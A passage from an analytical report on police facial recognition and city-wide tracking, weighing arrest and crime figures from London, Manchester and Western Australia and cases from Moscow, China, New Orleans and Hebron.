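North Tyneside's initial cost was about £300,000 for just over 200 cameras, or a little under £1,500 each. At that price, replacing all of Britain's roughly 140,000 council cameras would cost about £210 million. This excludes software subscriptions, maintenance, staff and all privately owned cameras. A national government that wanted such a system could still afford that sum, and councils replace worn-out cameras anyway.

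No act of Parliament specifically governs ANPR. It operates under data protection law, common law and other general legislation, and Home Office standards set the detailed rules. Police facial recognition has grown on a similar basis, ahead of the law that the government proposed in November 2026. The lack of a specific law has not so far stopped the police from building a national tracking system.

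### Which obstacles are technical and which are choices

Some obstacles to tracking people from camera to camera are matters of policy, which an organisation could remove immediately with the equipment it already has. Others are technical and would remain even if the policy changed. An ordinary town-centre camera filming the whole width of a street will not match faces, whatever the rules allow. Software that links people across distant street cameras still makes too many mistakes to follow everyone automatically.

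Preston could probably extend its watchlist from one camera to 130 by changing some settings. The Met could stop deleting the templates of passers-by, which would let its software begin to link people across cameras. Opening driving-licence photographs to face searches would take permission and some computing work, but no new pictures. Money and staff limit how much an organisation can do at once, though a government can choose to provide more of both.

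Rules can make a policy choice hard to reverse. Before Carmarthenshire could use facial recognition, it would have to assess the effect on people's data, conduct an ethical review and get formal approval from a senior official. A setting that one manager can change offers much less protection, and people walking past the camera would not notice the difference.

The technical obstacles are also shrinking without anyone having to decide to build a tracking system. Many of the cameras that manufacturers now sell to councils include facial recognition, though some councils have not switched it on. As old cameras wear out, more councils will own equipment that can match faces, and only their own rules will stop them from using it to do so.

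## The policing case and its evidence

Police forces want more face-matching cameras because they believe the cameras find people officers would otherwise miss. The strongest version of their argument is that the courts and the police are looking for thousands of people at any one time, and most of them still shop, travel and go out, so they pass places where a camera could see them. Forces also argue that software can compare every passing face with the whole list, which no officer could do from memory, and that finding people this way costs less than sending officers to knock on doors. In their view, arrests stop some of these people from offending again, the risk of arrest deters others, and the cameras barely affect everyone else because the software deletes their templates immediately.

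The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching" when the Home Office announced plans for a new law. The evidence is much better for some steps of the policing case than for others. A force can make many arrests using facial recognition without reducing crime, for example if it would have caught the same people a week later.

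### Do wanted people walk past the cameras?

The Met ran 130 live deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, with an average of 15,537 faces on the watchlist, so the police have many people to look for. Not all of them are wanted for arrest. The Met's policy also allows a watchlist to include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, so that officers can check whether they are complying.

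The cameras scanned 1,707,194 people in those 130 deployments, or about 13,100 each time. That is a small share of London's nine million people, and most people on a watchlist will be somewhere else on any given day. In the Ilford deployment of January 2026, the cameras scanned the equivalent of 0.2% of London's population. If the 16,843 people on the watchlist had all lived in London and been as likely to walk past as anyone else, about 34 of them would have done so. Software that recognises 79% of listed people would have flagged 27 of those 34, but the Ilford deployment produced only 12 flags.

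The shortfall may have arisen because some people on the list live outside London or avoid busy places, some of the photographs are old, and the count of faces includes people who walked past more than once. Still, 12 is not far below 27, which suggests that many wanted people lead fairly ordinary lives in public. The police can also find more of them by repeating the exercise in different places.

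### Arrests and the number of faces scanned

The Metropolitan Police's live deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time. South East Londoner reports 1,010 arrests and more than 3.5 million faces scanned in the calendar year 2025.

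The number of faces scanned for each arrest varies a great deal from place to place:

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Met, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | About 3,500 |
| Manchester city centre, four days | 73,718 | 13 | About 5,700 |
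| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | About 6,800 |
| Western Australia, five months in 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | About 11,300 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | None | – |

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Westminster's 34 deployments in 2025 averaged 4.3 arrests each. Croydon averaged 7.2 arrests per operation, even though Westminster's crowds were larger. Tourists and office workers are probably less likely to be on a London watchlist than people in Croydon town centre, so the Met should not expect the fixed cameras it plans for the West End to match Croydon's arrest rate.

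*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent about £320,000 on a railway trial of facial recognition that led directly to no arrests. Scanning over 500,000 faces would have produced about 44 arrests at the Western Australian rate and about 184 at the Croydon rate. Zero arrests is much too low to be bad luck. The watchlist may have been short or a poor match for the passengers, or the cameras may have missed people on it.

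Cambridgeshire Police scanned about 56,000 faces in Peterborough in the force's first use of facial recognition, according to *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026). The scans produced ten alerts, or about one for every 5,600 faces.

An alert often doesn't lead to an arrest, even if it is correct. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 40 alerts across the four Manchester deployments. Officers made an arrest after 13, recorded some other outcome after 13 and took no action after 13, while one alert remained unconfirmed. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which weighs up the case for a new law, reports that 46% of live alerts in 2025 led to arrests.

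### Who the police arrest

The Met arrested 962 people, of whom 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the force itself and 85 had breached conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. These groups add up to 981, so some people presumably belong to more than one. Over a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. Over a longer period, the force counted more than 1,400 arrests, which led to charges or cautions for over 1,000 people, about seven in ten.

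Big Brother Watch (2025) disputed the force's description of these people, arguing that most of those flagged were not serious wanted criminals. More than half of alerts do not lead to an arrest, and someone wanted by the courts may only have missed a hearing over a minor offence. But the number of arrests can understate the value of a few of them. In January 2025 an alert in south London led officers to a registered sex offender whom they would have had no reason to stop unless they knew his face. He was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

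Police also use the cameras to check on people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven, so officers spent most of these checks on people who were complying with their conditions. The stops may have discouraged some of the men from breaking those conditions later, but nobody has measured this.

### Whether it costs less

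The Met estimates that staff costs per arrest are up to 25% lower with live facial recognition than with traditional tactics. The 25% is a maximum rather than an average, and it leaves out the cost of cameras, vans and software. If a traditional arrest takes £1,000 of staff time, the 1,010 arrests in 2025 would have saved at most about £250,000, and the equipment would have to cost less than that each year to pay for itself. At £4,000 per traditional arrest, the saving would be at most about £1 million.

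The Met often quotes a figure of one arrest every 35 minutes for Croydon, but how efficient that is depends on how many people were working. The figure implies that the cameras ran for about 101 hours, or a little over four hours per operation. If 20 officers and staff took part each time, each arrest took nearly 12 hours of their combined time. That could still be an efficient use of time, since a detective can easily spend longer looking for one person who has moved house.

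The value of the arrests depends on what would have happened without the cameras. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so traditional tactics had clearly failed. Someone who missed a court date last month might soon have turned up at a police station or been stopped for speeding. The cameras would then have brought the arrest forward, which is useful but worth less than an arrest that would never have happened otherwise. The forces do not publish how long the people they arrested had been wanted. A table of this would improve the evidence considerably.

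### The fall in crime in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the six-month pilot and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%, both compared with the same six months a year earlier. The force gave no figures for a similar area without cameras. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force also offered no evidence linking the fall in violence against women and girls to facial recognition.

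Using a comparison area can greatly change the estimated effect of the cameras. In a hypothetical example, Croydon town centre had 1,000 crimes in the earlier period and 895 during the pilot, while a similar town centre without cameras went from 1,000 to 920. Without the pilot, Croydon would probably have had about 920 crimes too. The cameras could then have prevented about 25 crimes, a reduction of 2.7% instead of 10.5%. If crime in the other town centre had risen, the same method would show a larger reduction than the Met claimed.

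The figures also don't include the number of offences. A 21% fall in violence against women and girls could easily be due to chance if offences fell from 100 to 79, but this would be very unlikely if they fell from 1,000 to 790.

The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot. Crime tends to fall in places chosen when it is unusually high, whatever the police do, because part of the peak was temporary. The force also sent neighbourhood officers to every operation, and more officers on a street can reduce crime without any cameras. Some offenders may have moved to other parts of Croydon.

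However, the 10.5% could understate the full effect of facial recognition. The Met chose Croydon partly because earlier deployments there had gone well. If some of those took place in the comparison period, the 10.5% measures the difference between fixed cameras and vans.

The cameras were on for about 101 of the pilot's roughly 4,400 hours, or 2.3% of the time. For deterrence to explain much of the fall, people must also have stayed away or behaved differently while the cameras were off. That is possible, since passers-by may not be able to tell whether a camera on a lamp post is running. Arrests could also have had a lasting effect. The Met says 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, and if even ten of the 173 people were prolific shoplifters, removing them could prevent a lot of crime in one town centre. We think the pilot probably reduced crime somewhat, but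 the published figures cannot show by how much.

In January the Met reported 103 arrests from the first 13 operations and a 12% fall in crime in the ward of Fairfield (Metropolitan Police, *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, 2026). The force promised an evaluation "in the coming months" and had no plans to install fixed cameras elsewhere in London, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. By late June it had announced the West End cameras, citing the fall in crime in Croydon as a reason. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the pilot.

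The Met already has most of what it needs for a proper test. It divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides, and scores each one by how many crimes happened there over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they fell on. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Met, told the High Court that the fixed grid lets the force compare the effects of its tactics over time, as Holgate and Farbey record. Each hexagon covers about a tenth of a square kilometre, so London has around 15,000. The force could take 100 similar hotspots, choose 50 at random for cameras and send the same number of officers to all 100. Any difference in crime between the two groups would then be due to the cameras or to chance. The force could also check the neighbouring hexagons to see whether crime had moved there.

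The Met has also linked facial recognition to a fall in London's murder rate. That link would be even harder to establish, because London has about 100 murders a year, and a number that size can easily change by ten from one year to the next by chance.

### Studies with a comparison group

The best-known quasi-experiment, a study comparing places with and without a policy that was not assigned at random, covers American cities. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) used data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. After police adopted facial recognition, cities had lower rates of serious violence and murder than would otherwise be expected, with no sign of a wider racial gap in arrests for violence. But police departments that buy facial recognition may well be making other improvements at the same time. American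 police also mainly use it to search stored pictures after a crime, so the study is more relevant to solving cases than to scanning crowds.

Researchers have studied ordinary CCTV much more thoroughly. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with places without. The effect was largest in car parks, and schemes worked better when operators actively watched the screens. The review found no significant reduction in violent crime. Facial recognition might do better because it leads to the arrest of particular people, whereas ordinary cameras mostly rely on deterring offenders. Still, a 21% fall in violence against women and girls would be surprising given the results for ordinary CCTV, which is a good reason to want a comparison area before accepting the figure.

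The government expects more arrests to reduce crime, but its own assessment puts no monetary value on this benefit, partly because ministers had not yet designed the law. The Home Office also wrote that it needed more evidence on how effective the technology is before it could estimate the costs to the courts. Computer Weekly reports that police trials on real streets have not produced clear evidence of benefits.

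Asress Gikay, who teaches law and AI at Brunel University, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that bans and pauses prevent the police from gathering the evidence needed to regulate the technology well. He adds that campaigners once opposed CCTV too, and many people now consider it indispensable for solving crimes. He is right that nobody can evaluate a system that the police are barred from using. But the Met has used live facial recognition since 2016, and the results it publishes are still mostly counts of arrests. More deployments will not provide the missing evidence unless somebody plans a comparison beforehand.

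### How small the burden is

For each arrest in London in 2025, the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces, nearly all of people the police had no interest in. Supporters reply that being scanned barely affects those people. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2020, finding that the effect on a passer-by who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped was negligible, and that the number of people scanned did not give it more weight.

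False alerts are rare, and the Met says that none has ever led to an arrest. Police in Western Australia also say that none of their nine false alerts led to an arrest, although officers approached someone each time, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia objects to the scanning itself, because the police had no reasonable suspicion of the people they scanned.

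The burden also falls unevenly, because someone who lives beside a hotspot may pass the cameras every week and someone in a quiet suburb may never see them. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has criticised the Met for using the cameras in areas with larger Black populations and called for a pause in their use (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026).

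### Surveys of public support

Most people in Britain support police use of facial recognition, but the size of the majority depends on what they are asked about:

- Two in three people supported police use in a survey for the Home Office. They also worried about misuse, hacking, false identification and data privacy.
- About 70% supported police use in criminal investigations in a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. In the same survey, 46% thought the public should be able to opt out or give consent.
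- The Met said in January 2026 that 85% of Londoners backed live facial recognition "to keep them safe". In June its commissioner put support at around 80%.
- A majority of Londoners raised concerns in polling that Jaffer reported in August 2026. The concerns included errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance.

These results are compatible, since a person can support the cameras and still worry about mistakes. A description that mentions safety will probably attract more support than one that mentions scanning everybody. "Criminal investigations" may also make people think of a detective with a picture of a suspect rather than a camera over a shopping street. The 46% who wanted an opt-out or consent would be hard to satisfy on a street, where people can opt out only by avoiding the area.

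None of these results concerns following people from camera to camera. Someone who accepts a check at one spot might accept tracking to find a missing child but object to a searchable record of everyone's movements. A useful survey would have a separate question on each use and state how long the police would keep the data.

### The further case for following people

An alert at one spot is enough if officers are standing nearby. The police's separate argument for joining up cameras is that people move. A suspect may run from the scene, a missing child may get on a bus, or a terrorist may leave a bag and walk away. After an attack, detectives need to know where the attacker came from, whom they met and whether anyone else is in danger.

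A child who left home an hour ago, walking at five kilometres an hour, could be anywhere within five kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. If a camera recognised her five minutes ago, she must be within about 420 metres of it, an area of 0.55 square kilometres, which is more than 140 times smaller. A second sighting might show which way she is heading and reduce the area by another factor of four or so. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first sighting, provided officers can get there quickly.

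But if officers need 20 minutes to arrive, she could be more than two kilometres from the camera by then, and the search area would be nearly 14 square kilometres. Further sightings while officers are on their way would keep that area small. The case for live tracking is therefore strongest when officers are far away or the person is moving fast, and weakest at deployments like those in Croydon, where officers are already on the street.

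Police can use a watchlist to find a known terrorism suspect on the way to a target, but an attacker unknown to them will not trigger an alert. Tracking such a person is mainly useful after the attack. The Salisbury investigation shows how valuable that can be, and software could make the same method practical for a robbery or an ordinary missing-person case.

The police can also reconstruct a journey without tracking everyone in advance, as long as the owners of the recordings have not yet deleted them. The best argument for storing everyone's movements is that the police often learn of a crime months later and cannot know beforehand whose journey will matter. They keep number-plate records for a year for much the same reason. But the claim that facial recognition places almost no burden on passers-by depends on deleting their data immediately. A system that stored everyone's movements would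 need a different justification, which the arrest figures from Croydon would not provide.

The evidence on searches after the event is encouraging, but most of it concerns identifying a person from an image rather than tracking them from camera to camera. The police attribute 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024 to retrospective facial recognition, and South Wales Police estimate that it cuts the average time to identify someone from 14 days to minutes. For ordinary CCTV footage, *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) examined 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had video in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29% of all cases. Better search software might raise the 29% towards 45%, but it cannot help where no camera was recording.

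There is even less evidence for software that finds people by their clothes or belongings. Gikay, who supports police facial recognition, sees no robust evidence that such tools work, and warns that they could link an object to the wrong person. He would allow them only to support an officer's judgement, and only if they are shown to work better than officers searching by eye.

Western Australia's trial located ten people for welfare checks among 1.38 million scans. That is a benefit if even one of them was in danger, but it came from alerts at single locations, and the reported results do not show how many of these people officers would have found anyway. To measure what tracking adds, a force would have to compare how long similar searches took with and without it, and whether officers found the person. No British force appears to have published such a comparison. The system planned in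 Hammersmith and Fulham would be a good opportunity for one if the council and the Met start timing their searches before they switch it on.

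## Where people have been tracked

The best evidence that a city's cameras can record where one person goes comes from Moscow, where in 2020 a young woman paid an illicit seller for a month of records of where the cameras had captured her.

### A month of sightings for 16,000 roubles

Moscow began adding live facial recognition to its cameras in 2017. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which draws partly on the mayor's announcements, records more than 3,000 cameras with the software in September 2017. The underground got cameras with the software in spring 2018. By September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000. These figures don't measure how many cameras could capture a face large and sharp enough to match.

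Anna Kuznetsova was a 20-year-old volunteer for Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group investigating leaks from the system. She answered an advertisement offering access to the cameras, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent the seller a photograph of herself. Two days later she received a list of the addresses where cameras had spotted her over the previous month, the journalist Bacchi reported. She then sued the city's information technology department. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020) says that, according to her lawsuit, the data came from 79 cameras and was correct in 71% of cases.

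Nobody was looking for Kuznetsova when the cameras filmed her, so the record cannot have come from a watchlist. The system must have kept either templates or searchable video of ordinary passers-by. The record came from only 79 cameras, about one in 2,200 of those the city then had.

The account comes from Kuznetsova and her lawyers, who were campaigning against the system. But she knew where she had been that month, so she could judge the list well, and a campaigner inventing a result would probably not have made 29% of it wrong. If the 71% counts cameras, about 23 of the 79 were in places she had not been. Such a list would be poor evidence in court, but it could still reveal where someone lives and works, because the right addresses would keep coming up while the wrong ones would mostly appear once.

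The seller's access matters as much as the software. Roskomsvoboda has documented several leaks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* (2021), and the city's published rules on its video did not cover facial recognition data.

### The man with the cardboard figure

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without telling the authorities, unless the demonstration involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". The police decided that the cardboard figure counted as such an object.

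The judgment sets out what they did next:

- By 24 August the anti-extremism unit of the underground police had found pictures and a video of him on a public channel of the messaging app Telegram. Nothing in them gave his name.
- By 26 August it had his name and home address. Its report mentioned only "operational-search activities".
- On 27 August officers watched recordings from two stations and kept stills of him.
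- At about 10 a.m. on 30 August they went to his home and found him out. About an hour later they arrested him at an underground station, where, he said, they told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.
- On 2 September the unit asked for 20 minutes of video from each of 22 cameras at a third station. That is more than seven hours of footage, and officers had watched it by 5 September.

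This case involved all four steps from camera to track, though the software probably did only some of them. Police seem to have got his name from a face search and his location from a live match. Officers then traced his journey through three stations, apparently by eye, to gather evidence. They already had his address, so the live match mainly saved them from waiting at his home. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

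Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court accepted that they had, which was a sound inference from indirect evidence. The police had named an unknown man in less than two days without explaining how, and the Russian government did not deny using the technology, even when the court asked specifically. The government also relied on a decree that requires the busiest or most sensitive stations to have cameras that can identify "target persons" and to store the data for at least 30 days. The decree gives the police, the Federal Security Service and the transport regulator access.

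In July 2023 the judges held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and to freedom of expression. They called the measures "particularly intrusive" and required the highest level of justification for live facial recognition. Russia's justification fell far short of that, since Glukhin was peaceful, blocked nobody's way and had committed an administrative offence rather than a crime. The judges also doubted that the law was adequate, because it allowed the police to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, however minor, and the government pointed to no rules on who had to authorise or supervise a search.

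The court awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. It expressly left open whether facial recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as finding the technology highly intrusive but compatible with fundamental rights if detailed rules and safeguards are in place. That reading seems right, so governments defending careful use can cite the judgment as easily as campaigners opposing careless use.

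### Protesters detained days later

Glukhin was one of many people the Russian police detained after a protest had ended. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, counted 219 such cases in 2018, usually one or two people per event. The practice became common in 2020. After the protests of January 2021, the police took people from workplaces and university classes, and one person from a school lesson.

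The European Court quotes OVD-Info's argument that detentions in cafés, on station platforms and in rented flats may point to a system for tracking people around the city. A detention on a platform does suggest a camera, but police could equally have found someone in a café or a rented flat through phone location data, an informer or an officer following them. Those cases are therefore much weaker evidence of face tracking than Kuznetsova's list. Police files seldom help, because officers typically wrote only that they had "identified" a person in a video.

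There is less evidence for the rest of Russia. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* traces the wider network to Safe City, a federal programme that reached most regions in 2015 and 2016. In September 2020 the software company NtechLab announced tests in Nizhny Novgorod and nine other large cities, which it did not name. NtechLab has software to sell, and its announcement does not show that the police in those cities can follow anyone.

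### What China's tenders and tests show

Reports about China rely even more on what officials and companies say about their own systems. The police programme Skynet put cameras in cities from the 2000s, and Sharp Eyes later extended the idea to villages and small towns, partly by connecting existing cameras. Officials planned for Sharp Eyes to cover all key public places by 2020, but that target does not show what the cameras could capture or who watched the footage.

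In December 2017 the BBC reporter John Sudworth let the police in Guiyang, a city of several million people, add his photograph to their watchlist. Officers stopped him about seven minutes after he set off through the city. The film of the test proves little, though it is still a popular illustration of Chinese surveillance. The police knew he was coming, had a fresh photograph and had good reason to want the demonstration to work. A system that finds half the people on its list would pass a single test half the time. Nobody counted how many strangers it flagged or how many wanted people it missed that day. At most, the test showed the police locating a man, which needs one good match, rather than recording where he went.

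Procurement documents are better evidence, because a police force writes them to get equipment rather than publicity. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a contract of August 2018 in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province. A system of that size could have a picture of nearly everyone, whereas a British force searching custody photographs cannot name most passers-by. Reuters reported in 2022 that Chinese authorities were also buying software sold as "one person, one file", which sorts images and other data into a separate file for each individual and so joins sightings into a track. A tender shows what the police wanted but not how well it worked, and British councils have found that a camera can have a function that nobody uses.

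More direct evidence comes from records that, as in Moscow, became public because they were not secured. In February 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a facial recognition company in Shenzhen. It held identity-card details for more than 2.5 million people, along with places where cameras had recently recorded them.

### Do the purchases suppress unrest?

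Beraja and three other economists asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities to control protest. They used a database compiled from news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats that occurred between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative area that usually takes in a city and the countryside around it. The purchasing records included 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies.

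Unrest in one quarter led the police to buy more facial recognition software in the next. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 events, was associated with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in facial recognition contracts, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. After buying the software, the police hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

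It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with the most unrest buy the most software, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The economists got round this with the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain or poor visibility changes the chance of a protest in a given prefecture, and the police cannot change the weather by signing a contract. The study estimates

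unrest = b₁ × stock + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × stock) + controls

where "weather" is the amount of unrest that local conditions would predict, and "stock" is the facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter. If the software helps to suppress unrest, b₃ should be negative, because weather that favours protest would then matter less where the police own more of it.

In the basic version, b₂ is 0.92 and b₃ is −0.23, so one standard deviation more software cuts the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where the police had built up both cameras and facial recognition, the reduction was between 62% and 70%. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that richer or better-run places just have less unrest.

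The economists report in a footnote that cameras alone did not suppress unrest either. This evidence suggests that a police force with many cameras gains little control over protest if it cannot recognise the people on them.

The study has several limits. The result for b₃ is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level in the basic version, but is significant when the economists add all their controls. The police chose where to buy the software, and using the weather in the analysis doesn't rule out the effect of some other kind of repression that grew alongside it. News reports from a censored country miss some protests. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police facial recognition contracts in Xinjiang, the region best known for intensive surveillance of its Uyghur population.

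The study's main gap on tracking is that it measures purchases and unrest but not how one might have affected the other. The police might have followed organisers from camera to camera, identified faces in a crowd afterwards or frightened people into staying at home. The economists mention all three possibilities, but their evidence for them is anecdotal. They also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. We find the evidence that the purchases reduced unrest fairly persuasive, but it does not show that tracking was the reason.

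### A private network in New Orleans

New Orleans had a law against this kind of surveillance. In 2022 its council barred police from using facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool" and limited it to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still picture to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. An earlier draft also required a judge's approval, but the council dropped that requirement because the judges said they did not understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

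Project NOLA, a non-profit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, built a live facial recognition system in New Orleans. Homes, bars, shops and churches host its cameras, and the pictures go to one control room on a university campus. About 200 of the 5,000 cameras match faces. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that from early 2023 the system sent the names and locations of possible matches straight to officers' phones.

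In one 2024 case, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde stills of the thief from city cameras. Lagarde used a clothing search to find earlier footage of him, which included better views of his face. Facial recognition then produced a possible name, the detective checked it against photographs on social media, and the police got a warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later cameras in the French Quarter recognised him and alerted officers, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

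The original stills were not good enough for a face match, but the clothing search made one possible. The police report said that Lagarde had helped to identify the man but mentioned neither facial recognition nor the live alert. The Post based its account partly on Project NOLA's Facebook post. A police sergeant told the newspaper that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role, and that the detective had asked only for video, not for the man's location.

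Project NOLA's claim of at least 34 arrests has the same weakness, because neither the city nor the organisation publishes a full list. The official route through Baton Rouge had helped with one arrest since October 2022, which partly explains why officers preferred the app.

Staff can enter a name or a picture and retrieve every clip of that person from the last 30 days, so the network can produce much the same record that Kuznetsova bought. The network also follows some people continuously. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that about 250 people were on its "hot lists" in December 2025 and that busy days brought hundreds of hits, or around one or more per listed person. Some of them were wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde had added others himself because he believed they were committing serious crimes. He described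 showing the police how often drugs are sold, which drugs are sold and who is armed. Showing how often someone sells drugs requires a record of many sightings.

### What New Orleans has done since

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, after a captain questioned them and two months after the Post began asking for records. But the alerts kept going to Project NOLA's staff, who passed on locations by phone, text and email. In September, Lagarde said he was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

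*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes an ordinance, proposed by two council members, that would have authorised the live system and set reporting rules. One of the members withdrew it in August 2025, citing a need for further study. The police therefore had no permission to use live alerts, and Project NOLA faced no new limits. Kirkpatrick would prefer a system run by the city. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana, that idea also stalled because people feared that federal or state agencies would take control of the system for immigration enforcement.

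The same worry surrounded New Orleans's decision not to apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for police technology in return for help with deportations. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the city announced the decision on 31 August 2026. The decision did not affect the cameras already in place. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026), a hostile account by a local writer, described the network that month as still growing.

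Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a public one because any host can unplug a camera. This lets bar owners stop the filming, but not the people walking past. His refusal to let the police run their own searches is a more useful safeguard, although he alone decides whether to keep it.

### Checkpoints in Hebron

In the West Bank city of Hebron, the Israeli army gets a clear view of faces by controlling where people walk. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that a system called Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints and compares them with a military database to help determine whether they may pass. Some residents cannot leave their street without going through a checkpoint. Amnesty relied largely on interviews with residents and on soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans. The testimony describes in detail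 what happens at the checkpoints, but it is weaker evidence that the army combines these crossings into a record of each person's movements. However, a system that recognises someone at the same checkpoint every morning has most of what it would need to build one.

### Density, control or law?

Camera density does not predict which places track people. Moscow's 220,000 cameras work out at about 17 for every 1,000 residents and Project NOLA's 5,000 at about 14. Stockholm has 22 government cameras per 1,000 and Washington 44, yet the Post knew of no major American city that had used live facial recognition as New Orleans did. Counting only the cameras that match faces does not help much either:

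| Network | Face-matching cameras | Per 1,000 residents | Who can search | Evidence of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | Over 220,000, by official count | 17 | Police, other state agencies and, through leaks, paying strangers | A purchased record and a court judgment |
| New Orleans | About 200 | 0.5 | Staff of one non-profit | Police records and the operator's own account |
| North Tyneside | 193 | 0.9 | The council, at police request | A stated purpose, but no published case |

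North Tyneside has almost as many face-matching cameras as New Orleans and a little over half the population.

Central control is a better guide to where people can be tracked. In Moscow and New Orleans, one operator could search the whole network for one person. The operator does not have to be the state or own the cameras. Britain's number-plate system fits the same pattern. About 14,000 sets of cameras can record vehicles' movements across the country because every read goes to one database. Ten times as many council cameras with separate recorders cannot do the same for pedestrians.

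Central control shows whether somebody could track people, and the law affects whom they track and why. Russian police could use the system against a man with a cardboard figure because the law did not limit it to serious crime. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick stopped the automatic alerts because of the ordinance, but it governed what the police did and not what Project NOLA stored. Kuznetsova's seller would have had nothing to sell under a rule like the Met's, which deletes data on passers-by at once, but a rule about which crimes justify a police search would not have stopped him.

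A handful of cases cannot settle the matter, especially since these are only the ones that became public. A leak exposed the records in Moscow and Shenzhen. In New Orleans, the alerts ran for two years before outsiders noticed, and most of the police reports on the resulting arrests did not mention the alerts. A city with secure data and vague case files could be tracking people now without appearing in a comparison like this one.

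## What is lost when movements are recorded

The list that Anna Kuznetsova bought in Moscow gave the addresses of public places where any stranger could have seen her. People who object to such records therefore have to explain what is wrong with collecting facts that nobody hid. Some of their explanations apply to any camera that matches faces, and others apply only to systems that keep the results.

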